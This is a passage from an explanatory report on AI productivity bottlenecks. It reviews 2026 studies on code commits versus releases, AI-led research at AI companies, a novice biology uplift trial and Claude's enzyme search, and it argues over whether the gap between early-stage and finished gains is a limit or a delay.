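Adding across the rows gives the headline increases of about 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases, but the two aren't quite comparable because the releases total leaves out autonomous agents. For the first two generations alone, commits rose by 145 percent and releases by 30 percent, a pass-through of about 21 percent. The pass-through from lines of code is only 3 percent, but the figure based on commits is more informative because AI often writes longer code than people do.

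Demirer and colleagues modeled each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If output at one stage grows A-fold and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75·A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 228 percent increase in code makes A about 3.3 at the first stage. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code up to releases, predicts 9 percent more releases, close to the measured increase of 10 percent. Starting with an unlimited amount of code raises the prediction only to 9.5 percent. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain in releases that faster code-writing could produce by itself.

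The exponent of −3 corresponds to ρ in the earlier production function and implies a much tighter bottleneck than the published estimates of −1.2 to −0.15 that Davidson collected. Part of the difference may come from the gap between short-run and long-run values discussed earlier, since Demirer and colleagues measured developers within months of adopting a tool. The model is also deliberately simple, and its creators don't claim to have identified how software production works.

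Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice the maximum gain possible under the model for a tool that only writes code, so they must also have helped with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. Nearly all of the gain came from users of Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29 percent. For users of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex, the estimated gain was close to zero. Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled programmers, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the tool.

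Developers may also adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy project. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to one had no lasting increase in commits, and users of the other had an increase of about 23 percent, well below the 109 percent for interactive agents. The study covers public projects, misses most software that companies write for themselves, and does not directly measure quality.

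More app releases have not led to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or customers may not have had time to find the good ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also finds rising activity on GitHub, but cautions that the counts don't show how much usable software people produced or whether AI agents caused the increase.

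*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

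Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

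The company had ideal conditions, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In its older code the gain was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Reviewers became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Multiplying these shares by the totals suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The company kept its output rising mainly by using AI to review AI's code, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about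 19 to 84 percent.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, so quality did not visibly collapse. But reversals don't capture code that works and is hard to maintain, or faults that nobody has noticed yet. The study therefore shows that a company can use more AI to relax the checking constraint, but it doesn't show what the company gave up by doing so.

### AI research

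Companies that build AI use it for much of their own research, and most of the available measurements come from those companies. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. It has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

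These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly or speed up the rest as well. The actual gain from that 26 percent could be smaller, because tasks that AI leads still take time.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Neither company's measure shows how much sooner a better model arrived.

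The case for much faster progress relies on a feedback loop, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, of which 8 go to design and programming and 4 to training runs and tests. If each generation doubles the speed of design and programming for the next one, the following models take 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 months. Each model takes less time than the last, but none can take less than 4 months unless AI also shortens the training and tests, for example by making the software more efficient.

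### Laboratory work

People who have never worked in a laboratory lack both knowledge and practical skill, and AI can supply knowledge more easily than skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that knowledge helps. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

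Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

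The partial results favored AI. The AI group succeeded at growing human cells more often than the other group (69 percent versus 55 percent) and about six days sooner on average. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

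The gains did not lead to more finished work. In the cloning task, which required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Beginners could not easily spot these errors, so the difficulty of checking answers limited progress here too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put in writing.

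The trial is weak evidence about AI in 2026. Its models were about a year old by the October mathematics release, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make fewer errors in analyzing sequences. The trial also left out experienced scientists, who might get more from the same models because they can recognize bad advice, and the robots in the automated laboratories described earlier.

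In work Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, the company's scientists asked a newer Claude model to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

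Anthropic says the search in which its Claude model spotted a new enzyme system would have taken an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. People did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Outside scientists called the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The results had not yet been peer reviewed.

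Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years without publishing. The group had regularly used Claude and shared key findings with it, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

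If Claude found the pattern independently, it took 21 hours of searching to find something that Mestre says his group had found more than a year earlier. If his group's findings influenced Claude, the 21 hours exclude much of the thinking behind the result. Either way, a faster search may shorten the whole project only slightly. Suppose the search would have taken a person eight weeks and the full study takes four years, which is how long Mestre's group has worked on the system. Making the search instant would shorten the study from 208 weeks to 200, a speed-up of 1.04 times.

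### Whether the gap is a limit or a delay

The fields differ in how much AI has sped up the early stages and in what people are waiting for now.

| Field | What AI sped up | What reached the end | Main remaining constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hundreds of manuscripts, at about three hours of computing per result | Lean versions of about 42 percent of main results (Techno-Science) | Experts' time to check and understand them |
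| Public software projects | Commits up 180 percent | Releases up 30 percent, with no rise in app use (Demirer and colleagues) | Review, release and finding users |
| One software company | Pull requests per developer up 2.09-fold | Value of the code unmeasured (He and colleagues) | Human review |
| AI research | 26 percent of the work at Anthropic, self-reported | No sustained doubling of pace, self-reported | Work that people still lead, and possibly computing |
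| Novice laboratory work | Cell growing finished about six days sooner | No more people completing the core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Practical skill and wrong advice |
| Enzyme search | Weeks or months of searching done in 21 hours, by Anthropic's account | Function still unknown | Laboratory experiments |

Skeptics can read the table as evidence for the weak-link model. Even in software, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow or factories to open, most of the gain in writing code was lost before release. Fields with slow experiments should lose more. Skeptics can also point out that large gains at one stage are easy to announce, while gains in finished results have been small or unmeasured.

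The reply is that these systems are not superhuman researchers and few control laboratories. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over later stages. Autocomplete only wrote code, but the newest agents submit pull requests by themselves, and He and colleagues saw AI take over much of the reviewing too. Reviewing code and checking proofs are cognitive labor, so the software and mathematics results show a shortage of human attention, not a physical limit.

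The software data allow a test of this reply. If better tools were removing the bottleneck, a larger share of the gain in commits should have carried through to releases with each generation. The share instead fell from 28 percent for autocomplete to 19 percent for interactive agents, because the gain in releases doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, while the gain in commits tripled. This is only a rough test, because different people adopted the two kinds of tool and the estimates for releases are imprecise. Developers may also take longer than 30 weeks to turn extra code into releases.

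Connecting AI to more laboratories would help only partly. Anthropic could test all 20 of its chosen enzymes at once, but each experiment would still take as long as it does now. For the mathematics papers, more computing and more capable models could shorten nearly every step except people's work to understand the results.
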